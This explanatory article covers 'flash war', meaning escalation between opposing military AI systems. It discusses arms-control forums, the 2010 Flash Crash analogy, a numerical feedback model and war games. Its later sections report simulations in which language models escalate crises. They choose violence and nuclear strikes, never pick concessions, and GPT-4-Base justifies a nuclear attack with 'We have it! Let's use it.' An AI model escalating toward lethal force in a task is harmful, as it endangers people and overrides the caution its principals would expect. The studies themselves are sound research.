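# Flash war in arms-control forums: how states have discussed escalation between opposing military AI systems

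## What a flash war is, and where states discuss military AI

A flash war is fighting that starts or grows because opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and rebounded. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and for the past few years they have also discussed military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) more broadly, both at the UN and at conferences outside it. Much of that discussion concerns weapons that might malfunction or break the laws of war, but a flash war could happen even if both sides' systems did exactly what their designers intended.

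### The Flash Crash of 2010

Accounts of the crash give different figures. The most reliable source is the joint inquiry by the staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company set out to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, 75,000 in all. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the volume that the market had traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. When other firms' programs traded more, for whatever reason, volume rose and the selling program sold more too.

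The crash that followed was largely a loss of buyers. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser, gave the numbers in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, which describes how the staff did the analysis. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and roughly 1,000 some four minutes later. The price fell 5 per cent in five minutes and regained the loss in the next ten. During that recovery, hundreds of individual shares and funds plunged, some to a penny or less, before they also rebounded.

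The mutual fund company's program plainly needed a price limit, but in Berman's account it was not solely to blame. The program sold about half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, when the price was already rising, and its individual sales did not line up with all of the price moves. The order did its damage by changing how other participants behaved. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, shifted from neutral to net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45. Berman concluded that they had not directly caused the wave of selling, though they "did ride that wave down". An engineer who tested any one of these programs by itself would have had little chance of foreseeing the crash.

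Trading pauses had opposite effects in the futures and share markets. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back during the gap, and the price steadied and then climbed. In the share market, each firm paused according to its own limits on risk and loss. Firms told the SEC's interviewers that prices had been moving too fast, and that they could not tell whether the movements were real or a fault in the data. They cut back or stopped at different moments, which was prudent for each firm but left the market with fewer buyers each time one stopped. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent in the next, and Berman remarked that there was not $25 million in the whole market to buy them at the 23 per cent discount.

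The SEC then approved a trial of circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone at once. Trading in a share stopped if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. The trial began with the companies in the S&P 500 and soon expanded to those in the larger Russell 1000 index. In its first months, the breakers tripped in about a dozen stocks. Berman thought the idea was promising but said such limits treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause.

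It is easy to imagine a runaway reaction between two armed forces. A circuit breaker is harder to imagine, because no authority over rival militaries can halt them all the way a financial exchange can halt all its traders.

### Accidents of one system and accidents between systems

A single-system failure is harm traceable to one system, for instance to a software fault, a biased dataset or a misidentified target. An air-defence battery might fire on an airliner because its software classified the plane as an incoming missile. Investigators can find the error by examining the battery, and its owner can correct it without consulting other states. Diplomats often call such a shot an unintended engagement, meaning a system's use of force against a target its operators did not mean to attack.

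An interaction effect is an outcome of how two sides' systems respond to each other, and it can occur even when each system works as designed. For example, one navy might program its uncrewed patrol boats to approach anything that points a targeting radar at them. The navy across the strait might program its coastal batteries to point a targeting radar at any boat that comes near, and to fire if the boat keeps coming. If a patrol then passes slightly closer than usual, a battery turns on its radar, a boat turns towards the battery, the battery fires, and the other boats shoot back. Every machine has followed its specifications, and neither navy could have found the problem by testing only its own equipment.

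A flash war is a violent exchange that arises from the interaction of opposing military AI systems and moves too quickly for anyone to stop. People disagree about how likely one is, given that commanders can keep tight control over their weapons.

Inadvertent escalation, a rise in the level of conflict that neither side's leaders intended, is a much wider idea. It can build up over weeks as each government misreads the other's troop movements, with no computer involved. It can also follow from a single-system failure, if the country that lost the airliner mistakes the shot for a deliberate attack and retaliates. The patrol boats and the battery illustrate a third route, the only one of the three in which the trouble comes from how two automated systems interact.

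Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis has a strong incentive to strike first. Automation can weaken it before any weapon fires, because a government that expects its rival's systems to act within seconds of a trigger may decide that waiting is too dangerous.

### Three questions for a diplomatic text

The word "escalation" is so broad that a reader learns little from finding it in a resolution or declaration. A government can promise in good faith to prevent unintended escalation and mean that it will test its own weapon thoroughly before fielding it. The patrol boat in the example would pass such testing. Three questions help clarify what the states behind a text meant.

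1. *Did they name a risk between opposing systems?* Warnings about the speed or unpredictability of autonomous weapons are common, and they may refer to nothing more than a weapon that outruns its own crew. Unless the drafters mention the other side's systems, a reader cannot tell whether they had interaction in view at all.
2. *Did they accept that the harm can arise without malfunction?* Drafters who trace every accident to a defect will recommend remedies for defects: testing, operator training, legal review. All of these are worth having, and a country can carry them out at home. They do not touch a case in which there is no defect to find.
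3. *Did they propose a measure that needs both sides?* If the fault lies in the pairing, someone has to deal with the pair. Rivals might notify each other of deployments, keep a hotline open or agree on distances that their uncrewed craft will respect. Such steps, by which rivals reduce the risk of misreading each other, go by the name of confidence-building measures. The trading firms of 2010 are a warning about the alternative, since each of them took precautions alone and together they deepened the fall.

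The answers can differ. States could set up a hotline with only faulty weapons in mind, or they could describe the interaction of two systems quite accurately and then recommend only national testing. Even when the answer is "no", delegates may understand a danger well and leave it out because their forum has no remit to deal with it, or because one government would object.

### The forums

The oldest of these forums is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty adopted in 1980. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), showed 128 parties in March 2025 and four more states that had signed but not ratified. The treaty's bans and limits are in protocols, which the parties can add to. There are now five, covering weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States choose which protocols to join and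 are legally bound by those they join. The fifth, on explosive remnants of war, had 99 parties on the same list. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that nobody openly objects. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes this as a de facto veto for any state that wants to block progress, and notes that the parties adopted their latest protocol in 2003.

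The CCW applies two general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the body of rules on how wars may be fought, as Blanchard and Goussac (2025) explain in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. One forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the other forbids weapons of a kind that causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Both concern conduct once fighting is under way, above all what a weapon does to the people it hits. The UN Charter governs whether a state may go to war, and IHL offers little guidance on preventing accidental war. In the example of the strait, the boats and the battery could destroy each other and start a war that neither government wanted without breaking either rule.

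Within the CCW, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) handles the work on autonomous weapons. The parties set it up in 2016, and it first met in 2017. It discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which identify, select and engage targets without a human operator carrying out those tasks. Parties, other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may all take part. The group works by consensus and reports to the parties, and nothing it writes is binding unless the parties turn it into a protocol and states then join. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reproduces the mandate for 2024 and 2025, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be a treaty. Delegates call the chair's successive drafts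 from 2024 onwards the rolling text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the parties had given the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, with the legal form still undecided.

The GGE's scope to discuss escalation is less clear than the treaty's legal basis suggests. Blanchard and Goussac, who interviewed officials from all of the UN's regional groups, report that most states see the security aspects of autonomous weapons and military AI as outside the group's remit. Yet Digital Watch lists among the group's topics the options for meeting "humanitarian and international security challenges". The narrow reading therefore comes partly from habit and preference, as well as from the mandate. The restriction to lethal autonomous weapons is firmer, and it matters a good deal for flash war because an AI program that reads sensor data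 and advises a commander to launch is not itself a weapon that selects and engages targets, though it could be one of two opposing systems whose interaction escalates a conflict.

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, in New York, is free of both limits. It deals with disarmament and international security in general, and includes all 193 UN members. It can pass a resolution by majority vote and send it to the full Assembly. Autonomous weapons have been on its agenda since 2022, and Blanchard and Goussac note that delegates there have discussed matters that the GGE has not addressed, including unintended escalation. In 2024 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on military AI as a whole. The Assembly cannot bind states to disarmament measures, because its resolutions on them are recommendations.

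A forum's decision rule determines whether one country can block a decision. On 29 October 2026, by Løvold's count, 163 countries in the First Committee supported a call for the CCW to move on to negotiating an instrument on LAWS, five voted against and nine abstained. The United States and Russia were among the five. They were outvoted in New York, but in Geneva, where the CCW meets, an objection from either would have been enough to stop a decision. Some of the officials whom Blanchard and Goussac interviewed, however, said that a majority in votes of this sort can give a false impression of worldwide agreement.

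Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Governments attend by invitation, together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Russia was not invited to the first two summits. The summits cover military AI in general, including advisory software and early-warning systems as well as weapons. Each ends with a document that governments may endorse without taking on any legal duty. In the 2024 Blueprint for Action, participants affirmed that military AI must comply with international law, but they promised only further discussion on developing measures to ensure responsible use. A number of states distrust rule-making outside the UN on principle, and they usually cited REAIM as an example when they spoke to Blanchard and Goussac.

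The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is a list of practices that individual governments endorse. It too has no legal force. The follow-up meetings are open only to endorsers and, according to Blanchard and Goussac, focus on helping like-minded states build the capacity to carry out the practices. This suits countries that want advice on testing or training better than it suits confidence-building between rivals, because governments that have not endorsed the declaration cannot attend.

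## How two systems that each work as designed can escalate together

The argument that two weapon systems can escalate together even when each works as designed owes much to Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund; Frank Sauer, an international relations scholar at the Bundeswehr University in Munich; and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Scharre titled one part of his 2018 book *Army of None* "Flash War", and one of its chapters "Bot vs. Bot: An Arms Race in Speed". Altmann and Sauer set out a compact version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017).

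In one scenario, both sides have moved swarms of autonomous craft close to each other during a severe political crisis. The control software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, by evading or shooting back, because a swarm that waits may not survive to fire. An exchange could start because of a malfunction, sun glint that resembles a rocket flame, or a sudden manoeuvre by the other side. The manoeuvre is especially relevant because it could start an exchange without anyone making an error, and the shooting could then continue without one.

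### Why neither side could see it coming

Armed forces keep the software in their weapons secret because an enemy who knew the rules by which a swarm evades and fires could write software to beat them. Altmann and Sauer, discussing treaty verification, judged that no state would let outsiders examine this software. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) treats some unpredictability as part of the design, because a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one.

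Secrecy rules out joint testing. Engineers can run their own swarm against a simulated opponent, but they have to guess how the real one behaves. Sauer (2016) wrote in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that an encounter between two adversaries' systems "could never be trained, tested, nor truly foreseen". That may be a little strong, since two navies that watch each other's patrols for years will learn something about each other's habits. Leys doubts that such learning would last, because both sides keep replacing their systems and lessons from an encounter between older ones may not apply to their successors. He is also unimpressed by a proposal from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to fit weapons with a recorder that explains their actions, because a report written after the shooting has started comes too late to prevent it.

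Software that learns is harder to predict. Leys's example is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the world's best player of the board game Go in 2017. When DeepMind released games that AlphaGo had played against itself, experts found the strategies utterly foreign. Leys worries that a weapon might likewise develop a strategy of striking first that its own commanders had never considered. But the basic argument does not depend on learning, because patrol boats and a coastal battery that follow fixed, simple rules can surprise their owners just as badly.

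### Why neither side could stop it

Some weapons already react faster than a crew can. The Phalanx, a gun that defends American warships at close range, can be set to engage incoming missiles automatically, because a crew that waited even seconds for a sailor's approval could lose the ship. Scharre writes in *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* that at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can work this way under human supervision. Leys argues that the supervisor becomes irrelevant once the cycle of action and reaction runs faster than a person can follow. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) borrows the term "tight coupling" from research on industrial accidents. In a tightly coupled system, one action directly causes the next, with little time or opportunity for anyone to step in. Automation tends to tighten the coupling.

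Rivalry could spread such weapons beyond close defence. In March 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the Pentagon would have to decide how to compete. Scharre quotes Work asking two months later how the United States should respond if enemy machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

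The strength of this pressure is disputed. In a 2021 paper for his think tank, CNAS, Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz described the military pursuit of AI as closer to the routine adoption of new technology than to a fervent arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) also rejects the arms-race label, but warns that widespread adoption could still reduce human control over warfare. A flash war could happen without an arms race, because two rivals that modernise at an ordinary pace will eventually have fast systems facing each other.

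Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no authority like the Chicago exchange that could halt both sides. During the Cold War, the time an attack took to arrive gave some of the same protection. Early-warning systems falsely reported attacks, once because sunlight reflected off clouds and once because someone had fed training tapes into the computer. Officers had time to check and find the mistakes because bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. Two swarms at close range would leave no time for such checks. CERL, an ethics and law centre at the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that without a way to halt all sides, a human in the decision loop may only delay escalation.

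Some of these steps are more certain than others. Military secrecy and the lack of a common authority are about as certain as anything in international politics. The claim about reaction time holds for missile defence, cyber operations and swarms at close range, but much less well for a submarine hunt. Informed people disagree most about the pressure to match a rival's speed.

### An illustration in numbers

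As a hypothetical example, suppose system A responds to each unit of force it receives with 0.8 units, and system B responds to each unit with 1.5. If A's side fires one unit by accident, B fires back 1.5 units, A responds with 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, B with 1.8, and A with 1.44. Each round trip multiplies the force by 1.2, so after 20 round trips A's fire has grown from 1 unit to about 38.

If B answers each unit with 1.2 instead of 1.5, the product is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so each reply from A is slightly smaller than the one before and the exchange dies out. The threshold between dying out and escalating is a response from B of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 per unit, which makes the product equal 1.

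| B's reply to each unit | Multiplier per round trip | A's reply after 20 round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.20 | about 38 units |
| 1.3 | 1.04 | about 2.2 units |
| 1.25 | 1.00 | 1 unit |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | about 0.44 units |

System A is identical in every row of the table. Its engineers could test it for years and correctly certify that it always returns less force than it receives. They could also run it against a copy of itself, where the multiplier is 0.64 and the exchange fades quickly. None of these tests would show them which row they were in. B's engineers have the same problem, since a B that answers with 1.5 would be safe opposite a system that answers with 0.6. If B's owner installs an update that moves its reply from 1.2 to 1.3, the exchange goes from fading to growing without any change in A, and quite possibly without A's owner knowing about the update.

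A fading exchange can still do plenty of damage. With a multiplier of 0.96, one stray unit would eventually result in A firing 25 units in total and B firing 30.

The model omits, among other things, limited weapon stocks and response thresholds. In the growing case, if B had 100 units in stock, it would run out on its fifteenth reply. That limits the exchange, but the prospect of losing weapons before using them is also a reason to fire early. A system that ignores small provocations would not respond to the stray unit, so no exchange would start. But a system that switches to a much heavier response above some threshold could turn a fading exchange into a growing one.

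People can intervene as well. If an officer switches A off, its reply falls to zero, and so does the multiplier. Whether anyone has time to do this depends on how long each round trip takes. The 20 trips take 40 seconds at two seconds each and most of a day at an hour each, but the force grows by the same factor in both cases.

The arithmetic explains how an exchange could grow, but it leaves out the political choices leaders make next. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that, whatever the technology, people will decide on political and military grounds whether to use nuclear weapons. Below the nuclear level, too, two governments still have to decide whether they are at war after 40 seconds of shooting between machines.

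### Faster fighting, hasty leaders and feedback

Writers on military AI often merge three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that fighting will become faster, that leaders will have to decide faster, and that opposing machines will drive each other to escalate, as A and B do in the illustration.

Fighting can speed up when only one side has automated. In remarks that appear in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can bring a faster victory but also a quicker loss. If one side's machines rout an opponent who relies on human crews, the war is short and there is no feedback between opposing automated systems. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the escalatory mechanisms they describe would not take effect against an adversary without autonomous weapons.

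Leaders can act hastily before any machine has fired, simply because they expect a rapid defeat. The United Nations' *Militarization Artificial Intelligence* includes the views of participants who feared that speed would work against caution as leaders came to dread the consequences of delay. Horowitz and colleagues write that a frightened nuclear-armed government might automate more of its launch procedure, put its forces on higher alert, give field commanders advance authority to fire, or adopt a doctrine of striking first. All of these weaken crisis stability. The remedy they suggest most strongly is confidence in a second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, because a government with that confidence can wait.

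Feedback can be slow. Altmann and Sauer recall an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. The price climbed for weeks before one seller stopped it, though either could have done so at any time. The escalation required only a rule that linked each price to the other and owners who were not watching.

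Horowitz drew a related distinction in a 2019 article and a talk of the same name. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, he treated greater operational speed and reduced human control as separate characteristics of autonomous weapons. A fast weapon may still fire only when a person tells it to, while a slow one may choose targets unsupervised for months. A flash war requires both feedback and fighting too fast for people to interrupt. It can start without hasty leaders, but they could easily make it larger.

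### Commanders who want control

The most practical objection is that armed forces will not field weapons they cannot control. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that militaries will act against their own interests. Militaries want systems that work, and a system with large safety flaws does not work well. They test equipment strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American forces. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, especially with nuclear weapons. Horowitz therefore questions why a military would fully automate its early warning.

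Proponents of the flash-war argument accept that militaries have reasons to keep people in the chain of decision. Altmann and Sauer cite Scharre's 2016 report on operational risk to argue that autonomous weapons could attack their own side far too fast for humans to intervene. Scharre also argues that no machine in the foreseeable future will match the breadth and flexibility of human cognition, and that a flaw in one machine can repeat itself across every copy. General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the American forces, said in 2017 that he favoured keeping humans in the decision to take lethal action.

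Caution of this kind screens out weapons that misbehave, but System A in the illustration works as designed and is what a careful commander would buy. Horowitz describes a life cycle in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. But even a commander who trusts A exactly as much as it deserves knows only that A responds with 0.8, and doesn't know the number for B.

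A firm rule that a person must approve each shot would do more, since it puts a pause into every round of action and response. But the rule is least attractive where exchanges are fastest, as the Phalanx shows. Formal approval also does not guarantee judgment. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, operators of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the operators had the final say over firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. In the same paper, they expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons than in nuclear ones. Horowitz's objection is therefore most persuasive for nuclear launch, and weaker for the boats, drones and cyber tools whose clashes might begin a crisis.

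### Markets and battlefields

A sceptic can fairly say that the Flash Crash is a poor guide to war. Trading programs meet in one marketplace, act continuously, and can send another order at almost no cost. Weapons have to travel, they can miss, and most are not firing most of the time. Horowitz and colleagues illustrate these physical limits with submarine hunting. A force must detect a submarine, classify it, track it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. Better software shortens some of these steps, but vessels still need time to cross the water.

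The comparison also fails when a participant stops. In 2010, the firms that withdrew made the crash worse because fewer buyers were left to support prices. On a battlefield, a unit that holds its fire removes its own contribution to the exchange, and in the numerical illustration, one side's restraint is enough to end the exchange. But the side that stops first may lose its forces if the other side's weapons are doing more than returning fire.

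The remaining argument is narrower but still worrying. It requires only that each system's output is the other's input and that the product of their responses exceeds one. War can meet these conditions without resembling a stock exchange. The physical delays shrink when swarms are close together and nearly vanish in cyberspace. Markets also have more than a common authority to contain escalation. Altmann and Sauer note that small crashes and interventions occur daily, so regulators keep seeing how trading programs behave together. Opposing weapons might first interact in earnest during a crisis.

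Altmann and Sauer argue that their warning is more than theory because civilian programs already regularly escalate out of control when they interact. These cases show that the mechanism is real, but not how often opposing armed forces will build systems that interact this way, and there is little evidence on that question. Horowitz thinks the evidence on how AI will affect nuclear stability is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim, whether optimistic or pessimistic.

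### Machines without crews

A clash between machines might matter less because nobody dies. Leys notes that autonomous systems are expendable in a way that soldiers are not. If two navies lose a dozen uncrewed boats in a minute, their governments can protest and take no further action, which would be much harder if sailors had died. The loss of an American RQ-170 stealth drone, which Horowitz and colleagues mention in another context, gives this some support. The drone came down in Iran in 2011 and left sensitive technology in Iranian hands, but the dispute would have been far more dangerous if Iran had captured a pilot.

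Altmann and Sauer argue that the same fact can have the opposite effect, because a government that risks no lives by sending a machine will send machines on missions it would otherwise have refused. Each incident may be less provocative, but there may be more incidents, and nobody can say from first principles which effect is larger.

The objection also concerns the judgment of leaders, who become involved after the machines have reacted. A battery programmed to return fire will fire on an empty boat unless its programmers have written in an exception. Its later targets may also have people aboard. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an autonomous weapon might hit a command system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, or that an autonomous cyber tool might stumble into sensitive military networks. The state under attack could reasonably take either as preparation for a nuclear strike,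 even if no one had been aboard the attacking craft.

### Time for leaders

Automation might also give leaders more time to think, by recognising a missile launch sooner. Horowitz suggests that this could allow more deliberate reasoning in place of snap judgment. Horowitz and colleagues add that better processing of sensor data could reassure a government that no surprise attack was under way, and that a rival that knew it could be seen would have less reason to try one. According to some former officers, even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, the semi-automatic "dead hand" designed to ensure retaliation if the leadership had died, was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning.

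The extra time that faster detection gives leaders is a serious answer to the worry that they will act hastily, but its value depends on the quality of the warning. In 1983, an automated Soviet system falsely reported American missile launches with the highest confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. Faster detection would have given him more time to doubt the system, but a culture of trusting it might have stopped him from using that time.

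Giving leaders more time does little to limit feedback between weapons. If two swarms finish their exchange in 40 seconds, a leader with ten more minutes will spend them learning what happened. The extra time is still useful because the government can use it to decide whether to retaliate.

Horowitz and colleagues observe in a footnote that some kinds of automation may help when one side adopts them but do harm when both do. For example, a country that reacts faster may strengthen deterrence and give its leaders more time, but if its rival also reacts at machine speed, the net result could be harmful. Each government would have good reason to buy the faster system, but could lose the time it had hoped to gain when the other did the same.

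## War games and simulations of automated crises

The numerical illustration depended on each side's response rate, and nobody outside the armed forces knows those rates for real weapons. Researchers have instead studied the problem through games. People or large language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) play the leaders of rival states, and the researchers record how far the crisis escalates. Researchers can learn a good deal from these games about what leaders and their software advisers might choose, but much less about weapons.

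### RAND's thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes the war game closest to the flash-war argument. People played states with heavily automated armed forces. In the scenario, set in the future, China dominated its region while Japan, South Korea and the United States tried to counterbalance it. All four countries had autonomous systems. Wong said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed.

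Junichi Fukuda recounted the game's moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for advising commanders, but the attack had a limited effect because the carrier had barely been modernised. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy for the exercise, and China watched without intervening.

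The escalation began when China, on its AI's instructions, sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the two fleets near the Senkakus. The fleets withdrew out of range with some damage and casualties, and China declared victory. The American side said that if play had continued, it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

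RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation". In Fukuda's sequence, though, speed seems to have played little part at the turning points. The Americans had time to puzzle over the destroyer, and the decision to sink the submarine followed several provocations. The crisis grew mainly because an AI had recommended a move that the other side could not interpret, and because China may have thought that attacks on uncrewed targets carried little risk. This still counts as an interaction effect, since nothing had malfunctioned, but it developed slowly.

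Wong's team had speculated before the game that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Something like that happened for a few moves, which fits Altmann and Sauer's worry that governments will take more risks when no lives are at stake. Wong said the first deaths made it "a different game after that".

RAND's explanation is that the two sides combined people and machines differently. Japan and the United States mostly kept people in charge of decisions and exposed machines to attack, while China let AI make many decisions but still had crews in its submarine and other forces. RAND thought China's arrangement was much more likely to escalate, because machine decisions leave less room for human intervention and dead sailors are a stronger reason to retaliate than lost machines. However, the more cautious arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting while China chose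 when to escalate.

A single game cannot test this explanation because the two sides differed in their players, aims and equipment as well as in their use of AI, and another group of players might have ignored the destroyer. RAND called the report exploratory, and the game is best read as a plausible path to war, without an estimate of its likelihood. Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

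Most other games with uncrewed forces have had different purposes. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to see how autonomous combat vehicles would perform in small engagements between American and Russian forces. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) examined how useful submarine drones would be in a conflict over Taiwan. A tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution came closer to the subject. According to Breaking Defense, the participants looked at how American uncrewed craft could avoid collisions with Chinese ones, and "algorithm-driven escalation" was among the dangers. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused or cheated. This conclusion is expert advice about a remedy and does not establish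 how often such encounters would escalate.

### The language-model games of 2024

War games are easier to repeat when software plays them. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran 150 simulations, ten for each of five models in three scenarios. Eight invented nations, loosely based on real ones, played for 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, a nation could send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list that ranged from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. One scenario opened with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and a neutral one with no incident.

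The researchers scored each action by its severity, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing and 28 for violence to 60 for a nuclear strike, and added up the scores for each nation on each turn. These are the results for the neutral scenario:

| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
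| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

GPT-4-Base is a special case because OpenAI had not trained it to follow instructions or avoid harm. It once generated "We have it! Let's use it." as the justification for a simulated nuclear attack. Companies do not normally deploy models without such training.

The score is a weighted count of actions, so a model that does more can score higher. GPT-4 never used violence in the neutral scenario, yet its score was more than twice that of Llama-2-Chat, which occasionally used nuclear weapons but took far fewer actions overall. Average scores rose during the games in every group, with GPT-3.5's going from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario, but most of the increases were not statistically significant. More strikingly, in some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the score rose by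 more than half in a single turn, with no pattern that the researchers could predict.

Some of this escalation cannot have been feedback, because average scores were already positive after the first turn, and in the neutral scenario no nation had yet seen a rival do anything. In later turns nations could react to each other, and every model built up its military strength over time, which looks like an arms race. But all eight nations in a simulation ran on the same model, so the games, like System A's test against its own copy, could not show how different systems would react to each other.

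In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human players in a war game. They recruited 107 participants with backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence and academia, and divided them into 21 teams acting as advisers to the US president. In the scenario, a US carrier group near Taiwan faced many small Chinese militia vessels, and the teams had to set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The models played the same game in sets of 80 simulations, generating the discussion among each team's members.

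GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched them on 8. GPT-3.5 let the weapon fire automatically more often than the experts did, while GPT-4 tended to use it only for targeting. GPT-3.5 also fired on the Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation last. The invented advisers rarely disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

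In the second of this game's two moves, every team learned that the weapon had not performed as intended and had killed Chinese militia members. The researchers then assigned China's reaction at random, so the Chinese government in the game could not respond to the teams. The experiment tested how people and models respond to the failure of a single system, and the experts and models never played against each other.

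Both studies are now dated, since developers have replaced the tested models several times. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still relied on the earlier study for an account of how language models escalate.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put different models on opposing sides. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to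 all-out nuclear war. Payne placed them on a scale, hidden from the models, on which the use of tactical nuclear weapons begins at 450 and all-out war is 1,000.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat or a signal, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

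All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule Payne had added to represent accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and only the affected player would learn that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the program turned both into all-out war. Both accidents were imposed on a single system in a crisis that was already extremely dangerous.

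The rules also rewarded escalation. With some exceptions, the side that took the more severe action on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalating was therefore a good strategy for a model that inferred this pattern from the record of earlier turns. The scoring partly explains the 95 per cent figure, so it would be a mistake to apply that figure to real crises.

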